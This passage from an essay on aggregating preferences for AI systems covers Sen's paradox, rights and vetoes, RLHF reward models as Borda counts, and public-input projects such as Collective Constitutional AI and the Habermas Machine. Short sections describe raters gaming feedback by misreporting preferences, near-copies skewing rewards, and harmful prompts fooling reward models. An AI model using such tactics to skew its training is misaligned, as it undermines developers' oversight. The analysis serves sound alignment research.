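3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle the group must too.

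The ranking is circular, so whichever option the group picks, another ranks above it. An agent that adds the ratings avoids the circle by ignoring the two rights, and it makes Prude read the book. With any positive weights, it would never choose "Lewd reads", even though that is the outcome when each man decides for himself.

Sen's conditions are hard to weaken further. *Theory Sen*, a version of the proof that a computer can check, explains that the theorem needs two people with such a right, because a rule that gave it to only one could be a dictatorship. In lecture slides with the same title as Sen's article, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), the circle remains even when each right works in one direction only, so that Lewd may insist only on reading and Prude only on abstaining.

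The problem can also arise without a shared book. In an example from Allan Gibbard, Alice wants a blue house and hates red, while her neighbour Bob wants a green house and hates yellow. They loathe each other so much that each would live in a house of the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. If each chooses freely, Alice's house is blue and Bob's is green, but both would prefer hers to be red and his yellow.

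### Ways out of the paradox

Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Gibbard and others argued that such a contract violates nobody's rights, because people may trade their rights away. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a passage that calls this outcome the two men's "joint first preference". That description is too favorable, since Prude would most like nobody to read the book and signs only to stop Lewd from reading it. Someone would also have to make sure that Lewd doesn't read it later in private, which a defender of privacy would find hard to justify. The contract justifies the outcome only if the men actually sign it, so an agent that merely predicts Prude would sign has no mandate from him to order him to read.

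Another approach is to assume that people are less nosy. Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people care about one another's private choices. *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* examines how far their preferences must change to avoid it. Under a mild condition, individual rights alone never produce a circle, but combining them with the Pareto principle still can. For example, Alice prefers blue to red for her own house whatever colour Bob's is, but the conflict still arises because she cares even more about his house than about her own. A stronger condition, which makes what a person wants for herself independent of everything else, rules out circles in both cases.

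An agent has to serve the neighbours it has, even if they are not like that. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds the same paradox in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. It argues that restricting preferences does not easily resolve the paradox in this account. This makes sense, because on Pettit's view a servant with a kind master is still unfree. Villagers who are safe only because the town happens to like them would be similarly unfree.

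Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, change the rights instead. In one of their solutions, a person may decide a matter alone only if the choice does not impose a "strong negative externality", roughly a serious harm, on others. This works well for the river, since the town gets no private right to build a dam that ruins the village. It works less well for the book, because Prude minds Lewd's reading very much. If Prude's distress counts as a harm, Lewd loses his right because Prude is intolerant.

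Sen concluded that anyone who values personal liberty may have to give up the Pareto principle in some cases. A milder position, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, applies the principle to the choice of rules rather than to every outcome. Prude and Lewd might both prefer a code that lets people choose their own books, even though this time it leads to a result they both dislike. This seems the best solution for a common agent, which would then follow unanimous preferences when setting rules for everyone but not when deciding what one person reads.

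### What protecting the village costs

The convener could protect the villagers by ignoring some of the town's preferences, by fixing rights before the agent adds up the ratings, or by letting parties veto a plan or leave. The total below uses everyone's original ratings.

| Rule | What the agent does | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Canal through the village | 7,500 | 0 |
| Ignore the town's wish to be rid of the villagers | Canal along the riverbank | 7,100 | 400 |
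| Nobody may lose their home without consent | Canal along the riverbank | 7,100 | 400 |
| Every party may veto any change to the river | River left alone | 1,000 | 6,500 |
| Anyone may leave | Canal through the village | 7,500 | 0 |

The right to leave costs nothing here because it gives the villagers nothing. The town wants them to go.

### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but he did not want to add all of them. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. A malicious man still belongs to the moral community, but his desire to do harm should not be counted. On this view, the 400 points in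 the table are no loss, because the agent should never have counted the pleasure of driving the villagers out.

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) objects to a wider range of preferences. It distinguishes personal preferences, about what someone gets for herself, from external preferences, about what other people get, and it objects to counting external ones, whether kind or cruel. If citizens who never swim want the city to build a pool because they admire swimmers, counting their preference gives each swimmer more than one person's weight. But fish, and anyone else without standing, depend entirely on the kindness of those who have it. An agent that ignored every external preference would leave them with no protection, so excluding external preferences is safe only if the list of parties is complete.

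Either approach requires the convener to identify the preferences she means to ignore. This is easy with the two canal routes, because they differ only in what happens to the villagers, so the town's extra 0.15 must be entirely about them. Usually people have mixed reasons. A townsman might wish the villagers harm and also want a park where their village stands. Wanting the park is a personal preference, so once he learns that the agent ignores malice, he has every reason to mention the park.

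The wording of the question can help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only how someone's own life goes, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social views. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences, while the answers developers collect to train AI systems may express either kind. The convener could therefore ask the townspeople how each route would affect their own lives. An honest townsman would then rate the two routes equally.

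A more mechanical method avoids judging motives. The agent works out how good each option would be for a party if that party's own experiences stayed the same and everyone else's lives went exactly as it wished. The town's adjusted ratings therefore assume the villagers are gone under either route, so both routes get 0.75. The parties first bargain with these adjusted ratings, and the result becomes the disagreement point for a second round with their real ratings. Prude and Lewd could still make their trade in the second round, but what each wants for the other would not affect where they start. However, if the townspeople mind seeing fishermen at the market, the method still counts that, because it is part of their own experience.

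Someone also has to decide which preferences the agent should ignore, and the townspeople are unlikely to suggest their own. Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), argued that filtering people's preferences can respect them, since people often have preferences about their preferences. Some townspeople may be ashamed of wanting their neighbours gone and glad if the agent ignored it. A sincere fanatic is not ashamed, so someone else must overrule him, using a definition of malice that he will reject. Dworkin doubted that a vote could separate personal from external preferences. Partly for this reason, he defended individual rights as a way to take decisions away from the majority when external preferences would probably settle them.

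### Rights and floors

A right not to be driven from one's home rules out the village route before the agent adds anything up. Nobody has to look into the townspeople's motives, so the man who wants a park gains nothing by lying about his. But the right applies even when there are good reasons to move someone. If the only safe line for a flood wall ran through one villager's house, the agent could not build it, however many lives it would save. Most legal systems allow a government to take the house without the owner's agreement and pay compensation.

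The convener could copy this by letting large enough gains override the right. But then a large enough crowd that slightly dislikes the villagers could override it too. To prevent that, she would have to leave malicious preferences out when she measures the gain, so a right with exceptions would still require her to sort malicious preferences from the rest, which the right was supposed to avoid.

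A floor guarantees each party a minimum result. If the floor is 0.5, only one of the four options qualifies, the canal along the riverbank. If it is 0.6, no option qualifies, nor does any lottery between them. Parties can also manipulate a floor that depends on their own ratings. The villagers could rule out the canal by rating it at 0.49. A list of forbidden acts is more reliable, because the agent can usually comply with every prohibition at once by doing nothing. A guarantee of clean water or medical care may be just as important, but somebody has to be able to supply it.

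### Vetoes and the right to leave

A veto protects a party from harms that nobody thought to list. In the river case, it gives up far more benefit than the other protections do, unless the other parties can pay the villagers to allow the canal.

For an AI system that serves everybody, the natural form of a veto is a rule that no action may leave anyone worse off, by their own preferences, than if the system had done nothing. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a given plan. Among eight billion people, we should expect eight objectors, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 3,000. A very capable system might search through thousands of plans and find one that passes. But no search will help if one man believes that machines should never act on humanity's behalf. He would consider any plan worse than inaction, even one that paid him, so the rule would prevent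 the system from acting at all.

Someone with no odd views about machines could also veto useful plans. One of Cederborg's fanatics, who want heretics punished, could count any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss. He would then veto any plan that cures a disease, because it would cure some heretics. If the rule's baseline is how people are today, even doing nothing may break it, because some people will fall ill.

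The obvious fix is to count only losses to a person's own life. The heretic could then veto the punishment, but the fanatic could not veto the cure. This is probably right, but it again requires us to decide whose life a preference concerns. For example, a father may sincerely say that his daughter's marriage to a heretic ruins his own life.

Leaving protects people when they can take what they need with them. A member of a team who dislikes how the shared AI assistant treats her can easily use another one, but the villagers can't take the river with them. People who could leave have more influence even if they stay, because the others may want to keep them, but this does little for people the others want to be rid of. Nobody can leave the reach of an AI system that runs the whole world.

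### Cederborg on individual influence

Cederborg's 2025 post criticising equal variance also argued that when an AI system does what a group wants, no individual member has meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about her, such as whether to help or hurt her, because the group decides and she is one voice among billions. Cederborg attributed the failures of several proposals for aligning a powerful AI to this lack of influence, and argued that the proposals can't be repaired while they remain ways of doing what a group wants. In Cederborg's view, a system that gave each individual real influence over the preferences it adopts about her would be a different kind of system.

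This is right as a claim about pure aggregation. The example of the canal through the village shows this with three parties, and Sen's theorem gives an exact version. If just two people each control one choice, a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can fail.

Fixed rights address only part of the complaint. A villager's right to her home protects her from the town, but someone else may have written the list of rights without giving her a say. The list also may not help her if the town builds a prison next door instead. A very capable AI could find many harms that its designers never thought to forbid. Sen's kind of right does better because it lets her make her own choices within some area, but someone else still decides what that area covers.

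A veto gives a person real influence, but an unlimited veto stops the system altogether. A limited one can avoid this. Cederborg's own amendment to CEV generally counts preferences about a person only if that person approves, and leaves other preferences to the group. Under that rule, the villagers could strike out the town's wish to be rid of them, and the agent would still choose between the dam and the canal by adding up everyone's ratings. Cederborg could reply that such an agent no longer simply does what the group wants. That is true, but the agent still serves the group in most of what it does. An agent can therefore serve a group and still give individuals influence, but designers have to build that influence in, because adding up preferences will not produce it.

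### Norms that every party could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer negotiated standards to a sum. These standards are contractualist, meaning that their authority comes from an agreement that those affected could accept. People can accept them without sharing goals, as drivers accept the rules of the road without agreeing on a destination. The standards allow an assistant to pursue its user's aims but not to impose unreasonable burdens on other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a demanding idea of fair agreement, under which developers must be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that no one could reasonably reject.

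This phrase comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) uses an example to show how his view differs from any view that adds up everyone's interests. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his. By the same reasoning, a villager can reject the route through her home, and no townsperson can reasonably insist on it, because the riverbank route carries the same water.

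The approach gives less help with the choice between the dam and the canal. A villager who would lose her living has a strong complaint against the dam, but a townsperson whose mother needs reliable power for a dialysis machine may have a strong one against the canal. If only the most serious complaint counts, one person's large loss can outweigh slightly smaller losses to a million others, which is hard to accept. Letting the number of people count too brings back some of the summing across people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow several rules. When judging harm, for example, developers might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly, or consult the people who would be harmed most, who also tend to know most about the harm.

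The practical case for norms is stronger, since a system can learn a limited set of rules more easily than billions of people's preferences. If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms the parties would hypothetically accept, or giving each party a separate AI system. Separate systems are fine for two people who want different novels recommended, but they don't settle what happens to a river that the parties share. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when a system does great harm to outsiders. They hope that parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

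### A fixed floor with pluralism above it

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a fair procedure can still approve terrible norms if its participants hold terrible values. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. An AI system that reproduced local values would have to follow such views where they are common, and a system that didn't would be following its designers' choice, which Kazeev and Phan want designers to admit openly.

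One proposal holds the system to limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override, including the extrapolated wishes of CEV. Within these limits, the system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. It may not break the limits to get better results. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and if it can't help within the limits, it refuses. It also adapts to local language and customs, and to real differences in values, such as how much weight to give family duty against personal ambition.

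Critics may call this a Western list. Kazeev and Phan grant that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each item can be judged by something other than popularity, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. They add that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a democratic process doesn't guarantee good norms. They would publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it.

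This floor leaves a large gap in the villagers' protection, however, because it governs how the AI behaves and gives nobody a right. An agent could dig the canal through the village competently, tell everyone the truth about it and break no law. Kazeev and Phan's own figures show the same gap, since hitting children at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions and 67 countries make consensual gay sex a crime. They define lawfulness as predictable, uniform rules rather than obedience to every statute, but a cruel law can be predictable. An honest system would tell parents that beating harms children, which has some value. But Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no outside benchmark and "must be aggregated", and a woman surrounded by a hostile majority needs protection from that aggregate.

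A floor that protects people would therefore need items about people, such as safety from violence and from losing one's home. No measurement will prove those items correct, so the parties have to accept them for other reasons. The convener could ask the parties to sign before anyone draws a canal route, when the townspeople don't yet know whose homes will be in the way. The townspeople outnumber the villagers six to one, but the next project may be a regional reservoir, and a city of two million would outnumber the townspeople by more than 300 to one.

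## Checking a finished system: who was counted, how, and with what result

The villagers' protections are worth little unless someone checks, once the agent is at work, that it respects them. Their headcount, ratings and weight need checking too. A villager who sees only the agent's decision can't tell whether it left her out, got her wishes wrong, or counted her properly and found that others had more to gain. To find out, she would have to ask:

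1. Whose preferences went into the result, and who drew up that list?
2. Who answered for each party, and could the party replace them?
3. What did people actually answer, and how did someone turn their answers into numbers on one scale?
4. What rule combined the numbers, who chose it, and did they choose it before they saw the results?
5. Was anything off limits, whatever the total?
6. What did the system do differently because of all this?
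7. Who could object afterwards, and could an objection change anything?

The convener could answer all of these questions for the river because she made most of the choices herself, but perhaps nobody could answer them for an AI system that thousands of people helped to train.

A check of a finished system can easily neglect its results. LaCroix argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, and gives the example of software that predicts crime from past arrests. Biased arrest records distort its predictions. People living where it sends police are the most affected, but they have the least access to the model and so the least chance of correcting it.

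### One reward model for many raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train chatbots. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second AI model that scores each response, so that the responses raters preferred tend to score higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. The reward model is in effect a common utility function for the raters, although few developers describe it that way. It receives the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity, so it can give each response only one score, however much the raters disagree.

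The standard method assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward. It then picks the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that these rewards rank the options by Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals.

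Suppose the raters were the 10,000 people along the river, and they compared every pair of options equally often. The table shows the share of them who would choose the option in each row over the option in each column.

| Option | Over the dam | Over the canal | Over the untouched river | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | – | 60% | 90% | **75%** | **2.38** |
| Canal | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 2.04 |
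| River left alone | 10% | 10% | – | 10% | 0 |

A system that maximises this reward builds the dam, whereas adding up each person's utility favours the canal. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted rate, so the rewards rank the options in the same order as their actual average win rates.

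Like the rankings on Habermolt, the comparisons don't record the strength of a preference. If the town rated the canal at 0.5 instead of 0.6, every comparison would come out the same, but adding utilities would now favour the dam by 6,900 to 6,500. No method that sees only the comparisons could distinguish these two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always rank options by their average utility. They also describe an exception. If raters differ only through random noise that affects every option in the same way, the rewards do rank the options by average utility. That may hold when raters judge which of two summaries reads better, but it is much less likely to hold when some of them would lose their livelihoods.

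Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps pupils apply to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poor families. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and that mentioning the grant lowers the utility of each by 0.01 and raises the utility of every other user by 1. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.192. But users prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that maximizing average utility would also be dangerous, since it would cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Cederborg's example of the fanatics is a good reason to take that danger seriously.

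Raters can also have a reason to lie. If the farmers pretended to prefer an untouched river to the dam, the dam's average would fall to 60% and the canal would win with 65%. A paid rater who compares two recipes has little to gain from lying, but an organised group that supplies feedback on political answers might have more.

An option that nobody would choose can change the result too. Suppose the engineers add a slightly worse second canal, which everyone ranks just below the first. The first canal wins every comparison with the second, which raises its average to 77%, while the dam's average falls to 70%. The first canal now gets the highest reward, although no one has changed their view of the original options. Developers usually use a language model to generate the responses being compared, so how many near-copies each response has depends partly on what that model tends to produce.

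### Making disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that gives each response a range of likely scores instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% when it learned from both. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that a single score would conceal disagreement among the raters.

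The ranges can also affect which response gets chosen. On prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data rated the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that scored each response by the low end of its range. The second model's accuracy in recognising helpful responses was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Scoring by the low end gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes a response most. This is sensible when they object to a response because it explains how to make a weapon, but it would also let a small group of prudish raters keep a chatbot from discussing contraception.

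Ordinary preference training does badly on the questions above. The developer picks the raters and usually writes instructions for them, so their choices may reflect the instructions as much as their own values. The chatbot is supposed to serve the pupils from poor families, among others, but they have no say unless they happen to be raters. An outvoted rater can't find out that she lost, because no one announces a result. The reward also doesn't show how different considerations were weighed. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The system might score removal at 3 and leaving the picture up at 4. No one could tell from those scores how much weight went to the child's nakedness, to the picture's historical importance, or to the fact that the woman it shows is still alive.

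### What the axioms ask of a reward model

Several researchers have tried to find a better way to fit the rewards. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) judge reward models by two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers a to b, a gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rewards follow that ranking, provided the model can produce it.

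A Borda count always meets the first condition but can fail the second. In the example with two canals, a majority prefers the dam to each of the other three options, so the dam should come first, but the Borda count ranks the first canal highest.

Real reward models can fail the first condition as well. They have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they can't give each response whatever number fits best. Ge and colleagues study models that score each response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that the standard method of fitting such a model, along with a broad family of similar methods, can violate both conditions. The model may give a response a lower reward than another even when everyone prefers it.

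Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose the features are extra length and extra accuracy:

| Response | Extra length | Extra accuracy | Rater's score | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly shorter, slightly more accurate | −0.01 | 0.01 | **0.005** | **−0.01** |

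The rater gives length a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1, so she ranks the third response above the plain one. The model's weights are limited so that their squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the long response and are almost entirely about length, so the best fit gives length a weight of nearly 1 and accuracy a weight of about 0.004. The model then ranks the third response below the plain one, against the only preference it was given.

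When several raters disagree, fitting keeps the weights small even if nobody imposes such a limit, because large weights would make the model confidently wrong about some of the raters. The limited weight then goes to the comparisons that are most common or involve the biggest differences, and small points on which everyone agrees can get too little.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions, but it works by comparing majorities and differs from how developers normally fit rewards. They also proved that a rule for models of this type can't achieve Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair, because it also needs information about which preferences are unanimous.

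The later work stays closer to normal practice. Hollender and Kraiczy first asked whether more flexible reward models would solve the problem, and found that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width whose parameters stay within certain bounds. They got a better result by placing conditions on the data. If the comparisons are spread equally across all directions and all involve differences of the same size, then under some further assumptions the simple weighted model never goes against a unanimous preference, though it can still go against majorities. Real data are far less even than this, so the result is mainly a reason to choose and reweight comparisons with care.

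*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that developers could run. On both artificial and real preference data, it violated the two conditions less often than the standard model, even when raters had compared only some of the responses or majority preferences formed a cycle. It still needs a faster approximation for large numbers of responses. For the problem of near-copies, Hollender and Kraiczy point to 2025 work by Procaccia and colleagues, who reweight the comparisons so that copies no longer distort the result.

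These repairs matter less for a large crowd of raters than the proofs might suggest, because a thousand people seldom all agree. They matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where such principles guide the comparisons between responses. If a model trained this way violates Pareto optimality, it can reward a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

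The repairs also don't help people with intense preferences. With the original three options for the river, a reward model that meets the second condition has to rank the dam first, as the majority does. The model would reflect the vote more faithfully, but the dam would still ruin the village.

### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers chose a group that resembled the country's adults in age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

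The vote took place on Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. It found two groups here. To rank the statements, the organisers took the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the shares together. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | All participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | **78%** | 0.27 |
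| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | **0.36** |

Statement B ranks higher, although fewer people support it. The rule gives the two groups equal weight whatever their size, much as Nash's rule does when all the exponents are the same. This protects a minority that is large enough for the algorithm to detect, but it also removes the questions that divide people. Participants split over whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty, and neither answer made the final list. When a user asks about taxes or vaccination, the model must still respond, and it then relies on the rest of its training, which the public did not choose.

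Anthropic's staff merged and reworded the surviving statements. About half of the ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. The public's list put more emphasis on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in a test that covered nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to the constitution of its commercial chatbot, Claude, which was a real but small change given the 38,000 votes cast. People outside the United States who use Claude had no vote, and participants could not reject the final wording.

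In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked several possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The people's rankings and the model's mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drew up possible amendments, and its staff decided which to accept. They adopted some, but did not at that point adopt others, such as allowing political messages tailored to individual readers.

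The participants therefore advised on a text they had not written, and the company kept the final decision. A reasonable argument for this is that a thousand people who rank responses for an afternoon may not foresee what tailored propaganda would do to an election. But the arrangement gave the public the most influence where the company had no strong view. OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can at least check whether combining the rankings differently would have led to different amendments.

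Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, in which it repeatedly surveys roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries about their hopes and fears about AI, whom they trust with it, and how they feel about matters such as AI companions. Participants answer fixed questions, write their own answers and vote on other people's. Because the questions recur, the project can track how opinions change.

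A thousand people is enough to estimate a worldwide average but too few to measure the views of small populations. If the sample matched the world's population exactly, it would include, on average, fewer than one New Zealander. A group that makes up 1% of humanity would have ten members, and an estimate from ten people can easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. The project also recruits online, which leaves out people without internet access, although AI may change their work and governments as much as anyone's. The project does not build the models it asks about, and developers may not act on its findings, so the Dialogues are better evidence of what people want than of whether developers act on it.

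### The Habermas Machine

These projects combine the views of people who mostly never deal with one another. A system from Google DeepMind instead helps small groups write a statement that their members can share. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who thought that political decisions gain legitimacy through free public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 participants in Britain and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

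1. Each member of the group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A reward model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, the rule that Habermolt later borrowed, and shows the winning draft to the group.
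5. The members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to produce and rank new drafts.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the one in step 3 predicts the preferences of specific people. The members' rankings stay separate until a known voting rule combines them, so an auditor could work out who lost at that stage and by how much.

Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. Tessler and colleagues analysed the statements and found that the successful ones kept the majority's position while including points from those who disagreed. They replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

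The lead over human mediators is clear but modest. The rise in agreement is hard to interpret. People may have understood each other better, or a well-written paragraph may have persuaded them. The machine is named after Habermas, a philosopher of public discussion, yet the members never spoke to one another and so never had to answer a stranger's question. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts or keep a discussion on its subject. If all five members believe the same false claim about crime, the statement can repeat it with everyone's approval.

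The voting rule ignores the strength of preferences, as it did in the river example. Suppose three of five members most want a statement supporting votes at 16, would accept one supporting them only in local elections, and least like one opposing any change. The other two most want the local version, then no change, and strongly object to the full version. The full version wins because it beats each of the others by three to two, even though the local version is nobody's last choice. The two can then criticise the winning statement, and the next drafts may move towards their view. But the language model writes those drafts, and a compromise can win only if it is among them.

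Sixteen-year-olds had the most obvious stake in that question, but the groups included only adults. Members had more opportunity to object than raters or survey participants usually get, since the process asked for their criticisms and used them. The outcome had no practical consequences, but a government that adopted such statements as policy would need a way for people outside the groups to challenge them and for members to say later that they had changed their minds.

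### A negotiated plan for Montreal's streets

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and immigrants, rated 20 images of the city's streets on four criteria, first alone and then in groups. Discussion brought their ratings closer together on all four, but they always agreed more about whether a place was beautiful than about whether it was inclusive. When they ranked the images instead, agreement on which places were inclusive or practical was close to zero or negative. An average score for "inclusive" would therefore combine answers from people who may not mean the same thing by the word.

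The researchers concluded that planners should bargain over such differences and not average them away. In a pilot in 2025, role-played agents stood in for the groups and negotiated a package of street improvements with the help of a neutral mediator. The method draws on the bargaining rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. The researchers compared the package with the best of the original designs:

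| | Best original design | Negotiated package | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 21.10 | 24.55 | +16% |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 3.20 | 3.90 | +22% |

Reporting the worst-off group's result beside the total is a good practice that the other projects could copy. In the river case, a convener who published both figures would make it harder to overlook the villagers, who lose half their utility scale even when the canal is chosen.

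The gains are weaker evidence for bargaining. A package can combine the best parts of several designs, so it might have beaten each individual design even if one planner had assembled it alone. A fairer test would compare it with a package that a planner chose from the same parts by adding up utilities. The scores also came from a rubric, not from people who had used the finished streets.

The residents had standing because their judgements informed the project, but only the agents took part in the negotiation. A wheelchair user could not tell the agent representing her that it had traded away the wrong ramp.
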